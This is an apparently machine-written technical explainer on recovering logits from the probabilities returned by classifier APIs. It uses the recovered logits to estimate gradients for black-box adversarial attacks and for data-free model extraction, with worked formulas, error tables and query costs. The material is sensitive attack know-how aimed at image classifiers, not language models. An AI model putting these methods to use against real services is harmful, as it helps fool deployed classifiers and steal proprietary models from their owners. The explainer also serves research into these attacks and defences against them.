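# Recovering logits from predicted probabilities to estimate gradients in black-box attacks

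## What a black-box attacker sees

Logit recovery works back from the probabilities a classifier reports to the logits, the raw scores from which it computed them. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, usually images, into a fixed set of classes. Companies rent out classifiers over the internet. A customer sends a picture and receives a list of classes with a probability for each, but not the logits. Attackers want the logits because several attacks work better on them than on probabilities, and because someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can use them to estimate how the classifier responds to small changes in a picture. Attackers have used logit recovery both to fool classifiers and to copy them.

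### From an image to a list of probabilities

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a network that researchers often attack, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. A neural network passes these numbers through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a set of constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the final output is mostly right. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the whole network as a chain of this kind that ends with a function called the softmax. The inputs to the softmax are the logits, one for each class, and a logit can be any real number.

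The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a panda and computes logits of 5 for panda, 2 for gibbon and −1 for sloth. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.37, their sum is 156.2, and the probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. The label is the class with the highest probability, here panda. The softmax preserves the order of the classes but turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. The panda logit is 3 higher than the gibbon logit, so the panda probability is exp(3), or about 20, times the gibbon probability.

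### Gradients, and who can compute them

The gradient of a number that depends on the classifier's output, such as the panda logit minus the gibbon logit, is a list of derivatives with respect to the input. There is one derivative for each colour value of each pixel, or 268,203 in total for Inception-v3. Each is the ratio of the change in the number to a small change in that colour value, as the small change shrinks towards zero. Together, the derivatives give the direction in which to alter the picture to make the number rise fastest. An attacker who wants the number to fall goes the opposite way.

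Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, starting at the output and multiplying derivatives together by the chain rule as it moves back through the layers. Each multiplication requires the layer's weights and the values the layer computed for the image. Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker who has all of this, including the network's architecture and parameters. Such complete access is usually called white-box.

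Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define black-box access as query access, meaning that the attacker can submit any input and receives only the predicted probabilities of all classes. Logit recovery requires this access. A query is one input together with the output the model returns for it, and the victim is the model under attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, point out that some authors also used "black-box" for an attacker who may not query the victim at all, a situation they prefer to call "no-box".

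An attacker who sees only a model's outputs cannot use backpropagation, because the chain rule requires the derivatives of the model's internal operations. *Prior Convictions* (2018) explains that the attacker can still approximate a function's gradient by comparing its values at nearby points, which is called a zeroth-order gradient estimate.

### What the attacker needs a gradient for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err although it still looks ordinary to a person. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce the best-known case, a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, with high confidence, after a faint pattern of noise had gone over it. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance; in an untargeted one any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner treat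 the search as a minimisation problem. For an image x, find the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while all pixel values stay within their valid range. The first term measures the size of the change. The second, f, is an attack objective that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier assigns the target label, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. The attacker takes many small steps against the gradient of this sum, which is where the victim's gradient comes in.

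Some black-box attacks do not need to estimate a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides black-box attacks into those that query the victim throughout and those that transfer adversarial examples from another model. Among the attacks that query, it separates gradient estimation from random search, in which the attacker tries changes and keeps the ones that help. According to *SoK* (2023), a systematic review of black-box attacks, gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible change to the image, while gradient-free methods tend to do better when the size of the change has a fixed limit, especially a limit on the change to each pixel.

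The other aim is model extraction, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as replicating a model's functionality, typically through queries to a public interface. The attacker trains a copy, the student, to give the same answers as the victim, either to avoid paying for the original or to study it before another attack. Training the student does not require the victim's gradient. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) explains that the victim's answers do not depend on the student's weights, so the attacker can treat them as constants when calculating how to adjust those weights.

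The difficulty is choosing which images to send. Truong and colleagues copied a victim that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy. The student reached 93.5% when they queried the victim with photographs from a closely related collection, but at most 37.2% with images of handwritten digits. An attacker without suitable pictures can train a second network, a generator, to produce images on which victim and student disagree. This is called data-free model extraction. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes as the image changes. Because the disagreement depends on the victim's output, the attacker again needs the victim's gradient with respect to the input, which black-box access doesn't provide.

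### What a service may return

How well anyone can estimate that gradient depends on what comes back from a query. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) sorts black-box attacks by whether the attacker observes logits, all class probabilities, or only the top few probabilities or labels. Rounding belongs in the list as well, since a service has to print its probabilities with some number of decimals. For the panda photograph the possibilities look like this:

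| Form of output | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|
| Logits | panda 5, gibbon 2, sloth −1 |
| Full probabilities | panda 0.950330…, gibbon 0.047314…, sloth 0.002356… |
| Rounded probabilities (two decimals) | panda 0.95, gibbon 0.05, sloth 0.00 |
| Top-k probabilities (k = 1) | panda 0.950330… |
| Label only | panda |

The order runs from most to least informative, though it is only approximate in the middle. Rounded output still has an entry for every class, while a top-k list may have fewer entries at full precision, and which of the two hinders an attacker more depends on the attack. A service can also return a rounded top-k list. In the rounded row, the sloth has a probability of 0.00, which causes considerable problems later because zero has no logarithm.

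Services seldom return logits. Truong and colleagues write that most return a probability for each class, because users find probabilities easier to interpret. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found commercial services that returned less information. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to 1. Google Photos returned labels without scores.

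The same authors ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with three levels of access to its output, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 5% of its range. With all probabilities available, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of about 2.7 million. Each setting used a different algorithm, and the label-only test covered 100 images while the others covered 1,000, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the available output. Still, the median number of queries was more than two hundred times higher with only the top label than with all probabilities, which is hard to explain by anything other than the reduced output.

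Model extraction is also possible when the API returns limited output. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016) used reported confidence values to copy models on two commercial platforms, and warned that harmful attacks remain possible when those values are omitted. *MisGUIDE* (2024) reports that early data-free extraction methods needed roughly 20 million queries, each returning the full set of probabilities, and that later methods need only labels.

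### Why attackers came to prefer logits

The preference goes back to a white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner wanted to break defensive distillation, a training method that had left earlier attacks with gradients of zero, and they compared seven candidates for the objective f. The version they settled on for a target class t is

f(x) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

This is the margin loss, the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the panda photograph with gibbon as the target, the loss is 5 − 2 = 3, and it reaches zero when gibbon's logit equals the highest of the others. The constant κ, which is zero or larger, sets how far the attack should push beyond that point. The main attacks used κ = 0.

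On 1,000 test cases with handwritten digits, the logit difference with κ = 0 produced an adversarial example every time. The same difference computed from probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases when the target was a random wrong class, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range, and in 18% to 53% when the target was the hardest wrong class. Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of probability objectives to the shape of the softmax. Along the path from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start, where the attack begins. If the panda logit is 20 instead of 5, the gibbon's probability is about 0.000000015. A change to the picture that raises the gibbon logit by 1 increases that probability only to about 0.00000004, but it lowers the margin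 loss by 1. The extreme case is saturation, where the leading probability is so near 1 that the computer stores or reports it as 1. The gradient is then zero, as *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) notes, and the practical remedy is to compute it from the logits.

Another result in Carlini and Wagner's comparison gets less attention but matters more for black-box work. An objective that used the logarithm of the target's probability, without using logits, also succeeded every time. With random targets and their preferred way of handling pixel limits, it needed an average distortion of 3.58, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference. The trouble with probabilities therefore came largely from using them on a linear rather than a logarithmic scale, at least when the attacker had them at full floating-point precision.

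Chen and colleagues adapted the margin loss to the black-box setting by replacing each logit with the logarithm of the corresponding probability. They call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network usually gives one class nearly all the probability. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) made the same substitution and showed that the new loss exactly equals the old one. Copying a model requires more information, since Truong and colleagues measure the disagreement between victim and student on each logit separately, and the difference between two logits does not determine either one.

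The first question is therefore how much information about the logits the probabilities retain. The next questions are what gradient can be estimated from the recovered values, and how much of it can still be recovered when a service rounds its output or withholds part of it.

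## Turning probabilities back into logits

The probabilities retain everything about the logits except one number per image. To see which number is missing, take the logarithm of the softmax formula. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, so

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Truong and colleagues write the relation as log p_i = z_i + C(x), where C(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j) is the additive constant. Because the sum runs over all the classes, C(x) is the same for every class, though it differs from one image to the next. For the panda photograph, with logits of 5, 2 and −1, the exponentials add up to 156.2, so C(x) is −5.05 and the log-probabilities are −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05.

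### Why queries cannot reveal the constant

Suppose the network added the same number c to every logit. Each exponential would grow by the factor exp(c), both above and below the fraction line, and the factor would cancel:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_i

Sending more queries doesn't let the attacker work out C(x) for any image, or how it changes between images. A second model with logits z_i(x) + g(x), where g is any function of the image, returns the same probabilities as the victim for every image, so no set of queries can tell the two models apart.

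Subtracting one log-probability from another removes the constant:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

The difference between two classes' log-probabilities exactly equals the difference between their logits. For the panda and the gibbon, it is −0.05 − (−3.05) = 3. The margin loss uses only this difference, so it can be computed without knowing the constant that separates the log-probabilities from the logits. The copying loss of Truong and colleagues, Σ_i |v_i − s_i|, does require the constant, because shifting the victim's logits v_i changes every difference from the student's logits s_i.

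### Subtracting the mean

Truong and colleagues estimate the individual logits in two steps. They take the logarithm of each probability, then subtract the average of those logarithms over the K classes:

z*_i = log p_i − (1/K) Σ_j log p_j

Now replace each log-probability with z_i + C(x). The average log-probability is the average logit, z̄, plus C(x), so the constant drops out:

z*_i = z_i + C(x) − (z̄ + C(x)) = z_i − z̄

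The results are the mean-centred logits. If the probabilities are exact, each result equals the true logit minus z̄, so the recovery is exact when the victim's logits average zero.

For example, if four classes have logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3, their exponentials add up to 23.2215, and the natural logarithm of that sum is 3.145078.

| Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability minus the mean |
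|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.864955 | −0.145078 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.117059 | −2.145078 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.015842 | −4.145078 | −1 |
| −3 | 0.002144 | −6.145078 | −3 |

The log-probabilities average −3.145078, and subtracting this average from each one returns the original logits. If the logits were 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5 instead, the second column would be the same, so the recovery would again return 3, 1, −1 and −3, each 0.5 too low. The calculation needs the probabilities at full precision, because rounding them to three decimals would noticeably change the smallest ones.

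Statisticians call this formula the centred log-ratio. Aitchison (1983) proposed it in *Principal Component Analysis of Compositional Data* for data that consist of shares of a whole, such as the proportions of different minerals in a rock. It is usually defined as the logarithm of the ratio of each share to the geometric mean of all the shares. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the shares' logarithms, so dividing by the geometric mean is equivalent to the second step above.

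The missing constant is familiar in that field too. In a later lecture, *Compositional Data Analysis*, Aitchison describes a planter that holds water, soil and seed. In the evening the shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and in the morning they are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Rain may have raised the water from 18 to 36 kilos, or wind may have blown away half the soil and half the seed. The shares are the same either way, and only outside evidence, such as an empty rain gauge, could show which happened. In a classifier, the exponentials of the logits correspond to the kilos and the probabilities to the shares.

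The recovery also has a geometric interpretation, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The K logits can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Points that differ only by the same shift in every coordinate lie on one diagonal line, and the softmax maps the whole line to the same probabilities. Points whose coordinates add up to zero form a flat surface that crosses each of these lines once, at a right angle. The centred log-ratio returns the point where the line through the true logits crosses this surface, which is therefore the closest point on the surface to the true logits.

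An attacker could pick another point on the line. Aitchison's additive log-ratio, for instance, sets the logit of one reference class to zero. With the sloth as the reference, the panda photograph gives 6, 3 and 0, while centring gives 3, 0 and −3. The true logits were 5, 2 and −1, so both are wrong, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer either. The reason to centre is the observation that the logits of trained networks, unlike the invented ones for the panda, tend to average almost exactly zero.

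### How close the recovered values come

Truong and colleagues checked this on victim models with three different architectures, whose true logits they could read. They measured the average absolute difference between the true logits and each of two estimates, the mean-centred logits and the plain log-probabilities.

| Victim | Mean of the true logits | Error of mean-centred logits | Error of plain log-probabilities |
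|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34-8x | −1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.88 |
| VGG-16 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.93 |

The true logits had magnitudes of around 1, so centring left an error of at most about 0.002%, while the error of the plain log-probabilities was as large as the logits. For two of the victims, the error after centring equals the size of the mean logit to every digit shown, as the algebra predicts if the mean has the same sign on nearly all images. DenseNet-121's error is larger than its overall mean, probably because positive and negative means on different images partly cancel in the second column. Floating-point arithmetic may also contribute at a scale of a few millionths.

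The large errors in the last column are also expected. A log-probability differs from its logit by log Σ_j exp(z_j). This difference is roughly the largest logit when that logit is well above the others. When the logits average zero, it is at least log K, which is 2.30 for the ten-class victims in the copying experiments. Truong and colleagues report a margin of ±1.3 on these errors, so subtracting one fixed number for all images would probably not correct them.

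The check covers three image-classification networks. It is strong evidence that the recovery works on networks of this kind, but whether it works on others depends on why the mean is so small.

### Why the mean logit is near zero

Truong and colleagues report the near-zero mean as a measurement and do not explain it. A likely explanation comes from the way classifiers learn. Most of them train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to logit i is

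p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the y_i, so these derivatives always add up to zero. For a correctly labelled panda they are −0.0497, 0.0473 and 0.0024. The same is true of softened labels, such as those in defensive distillation, because they also add up to 1.

The last layer computes each logit as z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where h is the list of features from the earlier layers, w_i is the list of weights for class i and b_i is a constant called the bias. The gradient with respect to w_i is (p_i − y_i) h. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so a step of ordinary gradient descent can change the individual class weights but never their sum. If the panda's weight for some feature goes up, the other classes' weights for that feature go down by the same amount in total. The same is true of the biases.

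Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. The loss counteracts this shrinkage for the differences between the classes' weights, because the predicted probabilities depend on them, but not for the sum of the weights over the classes. The sum therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the mean logit z̄, which is the average of the class weights multiplied by h, plus the average bias.

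Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, give the published version of the argument about the weights. They start from the fact that a shift leaves the softmax unchanged and derive that, for each feature, the sum of the last-layer weights over the classes at time t is

S(t) = exp(−λt) S(0)

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, and t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. The formula does not include the training data. Kunin and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on the Tiny ImageNet image dataset for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at several strengths of weight decay. The sums they measured followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. With very strong momentum, a technique that carries part of each step over into the next, the sums oscillated on their way to zero, as predicted. Their analysis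 concerns the weights, and the short derivation above extends it to the mean logit.

It is less certain that weight decay explains the means in the table. Truong and colleagues state a weight decay of 0.0005 for the student but none for the victims, which they trained with stochastic gradient descent. The instructions in their code repository don't give one for the victims either. The repository also shows that they took the victim's weights for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from an earlier project on data-free distillation.

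A rough calculation shows that the explanation is at least possible. Suppose the CIFAR-10 victim was trained with the same weight decay and batch size (256 images) as the student. Its schedule was 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped to 0.01 halfway. Without momentum, the sum of the weights would fall only to about a third of its starting value. With momentum of 0.9, a common choice, the decay would be ten times faster, and the sum would shrink by a factor of nearly 50,000. Since networks usually start with small random weights centred on zero, a final mean logit of 10⁻⁵ or below would then not be surprising.

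The same derivation suggests when to expect larger means. Without weight decay, the sum keeps its random starting value. Some training recipes exempt the biases from weight decay, so their average stays where it started. The Adam optimizer rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps need not add up to zero over the classes. A network can also be trained with a loss that doesn't use the softmax and have a softmax added afterwards. An attacker who sees only the probabilities cannot detect a large mean, because it doesn't affect them.

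### When the recovered values are not the network's logits

Applying the softmax to mean-centred logits always returns the original probabilities. The centred logits are therefore valid for some model with the same output as the victim, but they may differ from the logits of the network inside the service by more than a constant added to every logit.

The simplest case is a temperature, a number T by which a service divides the logits before the softmax. The log-probabilities then equal z_i/T plus a constant, and centring them gives (z_i − z̄)/T. In the four-class example, a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, from which the attacker recovers 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The attacker cannot determine T from queries, because a model with logits z_i and a temperature of 2 gives the same probabilities as one with logits z_i/2 and no temperature. *Enhanced Attacks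 on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* describes a softmax with a temperature in the training stage of defensive distillation.

A fixed temperature T does little damage. It preserves the order of the classes and divides every difference between logits by T, so an attacker who wants a certain margin in the original logits will aim for the wrong number unless they know T and multiply the recovered values by it. Attackers also apply temperatures of their own. In experiments with existing image datasets, Truong and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 to make the victim's output more informative for the student. An attacker can do this from probabilities without knowing C(x), which cancels in the softmax, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Aitchison calls this operation powering.

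Many services could combine several networks by averaging their probabilities. This changes more than the scale of the recovered logits, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose there are two classes, and one network has logits of 4 and −4 while another is undecided, with logits of 0 and 0. The average logits are 2 and −2, a difference of 4. But the average probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25, from which the attacker recovers a difference of only 1.10. This matches neither network's difference nor their average, though it does describe the ensemble's output. If the service averages the logits before applying the softmax, the attacker recovers the averaged logits, again without their mean.

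Recalibration can have a similar effect. A company may adjust its scores so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Adjusting the temperature scales all the logit differences equally, but other adjustments distort some differences more than others. Suppose a service made the four-class example less confident by averaging its probabilities with a uniform distribution, giving the original probabilities 90% of the weight. The recovered logit difference would be 1.82 between the top two classes and 0.38 between the bottom two, when both should be 2.

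The recovery fails when the scores do not come from a softmax. Some classifiers allow several labels for one picture and compute each score separately with the sigmoid function, p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−z_i)). Logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3 then give scores of 0.953, 0.731, 0.269 and 0.047. Taking logarithms and centring them gives 1.13 and 0.87 for the top two, a difference of 0.26 instead of 2. The attacker can tell that these scores are not from a softmax because they add up to 2, but sigmoid scores can also happen to add up to 1. Once the attacker recognises the sigmoid, recovery is easier than with a softmax, because z_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) gives each logit exactly, without an unknown constant.

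### Centring the student's logits too

A large mean logit need not matter for copying. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, a data-free attack on services that explain their predictions, describe the recovery as the inverse of the softmax "under the assumption that the sum of logits is zero". They apply it to the outputs of both models before comparing them, which makes the loss

Σ_i |(v_i − v̄) − (s_i − s̄)|

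where v̄ and s̄ are the mean logits of victim and student. Adding any number to all of the victim's logits raises v_i and v̄ equally, and the loss stays the same. The same holds for the student. The attacker therefore gets exactly the value that the true logits would give, and the assumption of a zero sum becomes a convention that costs nothing.

The loss on centred logits is arguably a better measure of disagreement than the original loss. For example, a victim with logits of 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5 and a student with logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3 return identical probabilities, but the loss on their true logits is 2 because each pair differs by 0.5. After centring both sets, the loss is 0. The centred loss is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every class.

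Even if the attacker centres only the victim's logits, the student can match the centred values v_i − v̄ and so reproduce the victim's probabilities. A student whose raw logits matched the victim's log-probabilities would also reproduce the probabilities, but it would have to learn log Σ_j exp(v_j) for each image as well, a term that has no effect on its predictions. Truong and colleagues found that this made training harder, and their copies were less accurate without centring.

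## Estimating gradients from the recovered logits

An attacker who can recover the logits for one image can also recover them for a slightly altered copy. Dividing the change in a logit by the size of the alteration gives an approximate derivative, and enough of these derivatives give an estimate of the gradient. How good the estimate is depends on which alterations the attacker tries and which function of the output the attacker compares.

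### One pixel value at a time

Let f(x) be any number that the attacker can compute from the victim's output for an image x, such as the margin loss. To estimate its derivative with respect to the k-th colour value, the attacker changes that value by a small step ε and leaves the others alone. If e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else, the one-sided finite difference is

[f(x + ε e_k) − f(x)] / ε

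and the two-sided finite difference is

[f(x + ε e_k) − f(x − ε e_k)] / (2ε)

When f is curved, the one-sided version has an error roughly proportional to ε. In the two-sided version, the curvature adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels and leaves an error roughly proportional to ε². A smaller step is therefore better in principle, but *Prior Convictions* warns that limited precision and noise make the estimate unreliable when the step is very small.

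A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 colour values. A full one-sided gradient estimate takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each altered value. A two-sided estimate takes 6,144. Each query returns the probabilities of all classes, so the same queries give the gradient estimate for every class.

Larger images soon require an impractical number of queries. Chen and colleagues calculate that estimating a two-sided gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds each, that is about an hour and a half for one gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of them. Their attack avoids estimating the full gradient. It estimates the derivatives for a small batch of colour values and changes those values before moving on to another batch.

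### Random directions

The attacker can also change all the colour values at once. Suppose u is a random direction, meaning a list of d random numbers scaled to have length 1, where d is the number of colour values. Moving the image a small distance ε along u changes f by about ε times the slope of f in that direction. Multiplying the slope by u turns it back into a list of d numbers. Truong and colleagues average the result over m directions:

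(1/m) Σ_i d · [f(x + ε u_i) − f(x)] / ε · u_i

The factor d is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient. With it, the average over all directions equals the true gradient if ε is very small. The estimate takes m + 1 queries, however large the image is.

The attacker gives up accuracy. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, derive the smallest error that such an estimate can have with one direction. If the estimate's average equals the true gradient, its expected squared error is at least (d − 1) times the squared length of the gradient, or 3,071 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Averaging over m independent directions divides the error by m, as *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) notes for two-point estimates. Making ε smaller does not reduce this error, because it comes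 from the directions that the attacker has not tried.

The table applies these formulas with d = 3,072 and a very small step. The cosine measures how well the estimate lines up with the true gradient. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Method | Queries | Squared error, relative to the squared gradient | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random direction | 2 | 3,071 | 0.02 |
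| 10 random directions | 11 | 307 | 0.06 |
| 100 random directions | 101 | 31 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 random directions | 1,001 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 random directions | 3,073 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Every colour value in turn | 3,073 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

The methods in the last two rows use the same number of queries, but random directions overlap and miss part of the gradient, while the coordinate-wise method covers all of it. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore suggests switching to the coordinate-wise method once the number of queries reaches d. Random directions make sense only for an attacker who wants to use far fewer than d queries.

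An estimate with a cosine of 0.02 can still be useful because it has the right sign. With one direction u, the estimate points along u if f rises that way and along −u if f falls, so to a first approximation, a small enough step along it never lowers f. Truong and colleagues used a single direction for most of their copying attacks. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the student's accuracy on ten classes never rose above 20%. An inaccurate gradient can also be enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, a single step misled a classifier on more than 60% of images when a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's signs were set correctly and the rest were set at random.

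The distribution from which the attacker draws the directions matters little. Many attacks use normally distributed numbers without scaling them to a fixed length. Ma and Huang show that this is not optimal, but at this image size it raises the relative error only from 3,071 to 3,073. Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, compared three distributions and found them about equally effective. The choice between one-sided and two-sided differences had a large effect. The two-sided attacks worked at every step size Hayes tried, whereas the one-sided attack mostly failed at a step of 0.01 and nearly always succeeded at 0.0001. Two-sided differences require 2m queries instead of m + 1.

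There is also a limit to how much a better calculation can improve the estimate from the same measurements. *Prior Convictions* proves that, when the attacker has far fewer measurements than colour values, the random-direction estimate is close to the least-squares solution, which is the shortest gradient that fits all the measured slopes. No other estimate that fits them has a smaller error unless the attacker knows more about the gradient. In practice, the attacker knows that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. The previous estimate is also a good starting point for the next, because the gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

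### Why the change in a probability can be too small

All of these estimators work with any f. The attacker could compare the probabilities themselves, but the softmax makes them respond very unevenly to changes in the logits. To see how, go back to the formula for the log-probability:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_j is exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j. The derivative of log p_i is therefore 1 − p_i with respect to its own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of another class j. Since a small change in p_i equals p_i times the change in log p_i, multiplying by p_i gives the derivatives of the probability:

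∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i (1 − p_i)

∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j, for j ≠ i

These derivatives form the softmax Jacobian, a matrix with p_i (1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j everywhere else.

Suppose a classifier gives the panda a probability of 0.999 and the gibbon 0.001. Every entry in the Jacobian has a size of 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. If both probabilities were 0.5, every entry would be 0.25, about 250 times larger. If a change to the picture raises the gibbon's logit by 0.1, the panda's probability falls only from 0.999 to about 0.9989. But the difference between the two logits falls from 6.91 to 6.81, and it would fall by the same amount whatever the panda's initial probability.

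### What the logarithm restores

The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y for the correct class y, already contains a logarithm. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, write its gradient with respect to the image as

−∇p_y / p_y

Here ∇ denotes the gradient. The attacker can estimate the gradient of the probability by finite differences and divide it by the probability.

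The division helps only when the probability is small. For the gibbon, dividing by 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and makes up for the small entries in the Jacobian, so a targeted attack that raises the gibbon's log-probability has a usable gradient from the start. This fits Carlini and Wagner's success with the logarithm of the target's probability. For the panda, dividing by 0.999 changes almost nothing, so an untargeted attack that lowers the panda's log-probability still starts with a tiny gradient.

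The estimate also depends on whether the attacker takes the logarithm before or after comparing the two outputs. Suppose a large step raises the gibbon's logit by 1, and so its probability from 0.001 to 0.00271. The change in probability divided by the original probability is 1.71, while the change in log-probability is 0.998. With an infinitely small step, both methods would give 0.999 per unit of logit. Taking logarithms first is more accurate here because the log-probability of an unlikely class is nearly linear in its logit, whereas the probability grows exponentially.

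Bhagoji and colleagues compared two ways of estimating gradients with finite differences. One used the cross-entropy, whose gradient they calculated by dividing the probability's estimated gradient by the probability itself. The other used the margin between two log-probabilities. On handwritten digits, the margin worked about equally well with steps from 0.0001 to 0.01. The cross-entropy was more sensitive to the step size and worked best with a step of 1.0, the entire range of a pixel value. They don't explain the difference, but it would be expected if smaller steps changed the probabilities of confident predictions too little to measure.

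### The additive constant has a gradient too

It is tempting to think that the unknown constant C(x) cannot affect a derivative, because constants vanish when differentiated. But C(x) differs from image to image, so its gradient appears in the gradient of every log-probability:

∇ log p_i = ∇z_i + ∇C(x), where ∇C(x) = −Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

The added term is minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities. If one class has nearly all the probability, its logit's gradient dominates this average and nearly cancels in the first formula. This also explains why the panda's log-probability hardly moves.

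In the panda photograph example, the probabilities are 0.950 for panda, 0.047 for gibbon and 0.002 for sloth. Suppose that increasing one colour value changes the panda's logit at a rate of 2, the gibbon's at 0.5 and the sloth's at −1. The rates for the other functions follow from the formulas above.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Mean-centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 2 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 1.5 |
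| Gibbon | 0.5 | −0.067 | −1.422 | 0 |
| Sloth | −1 | −0.007 | −2.922 | −1.5 |

The gibbon's log-probability falls even though its logit rises, because the panda's logit rises faster. An attacker who treated individual log-probabilities as logits would get the wrong sign for the gibbon and a rate of change about 25 times too small for the panda.

The margin loss avoids the problem because it subtracts one logit from another, which cancels the constant. The panda's rate minus the gibbon's is 1.5 whether the attacker uses logits, log-probabilities or mean-centred logits. The resulting gradient is the same as the true logits would give, apart from finite-difference error.

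Centring does not remove the unknown part of a single logit's gradient entirely. It replaces ∇C(x) with minus the gradient of the mean logit:

∇z*_i = ∇z_i − ∇z̄

In the table, the mean logit rises at a rate of 0.5, so each rate in the last column is 0.5 too low. Truong and colleagues found that the mean logit of their victim models was close to zero, but its gradient could still be large, since a function with small values can change quickly. As suggested earlier, the mean is probably small because the last-layer weights add up to almost zero over the classes. If so, its gradient is also small, because it equals the average weights multiplied by the derivatives of the features.

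### Measuring the disagreement between victim and student

In data-free model extraction, f is the disagreement between victim and student. The attacker queries the victim with the altered images and runs the student on them as well, which costs no queries. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i are the victim's probabilities and q_i the student's. It is zero when the two agree on every class. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, a data-free copying attack, train their generator to make this divergence as large as possible. Truong and colleagues instead use the copying loss described earlier, Σ_i |v_i − s_i|, also known as the ℓ1 distance between the two models' logits. They argue that the divergence loses its gradient as the student improves and that the ℓ1 distance does not.

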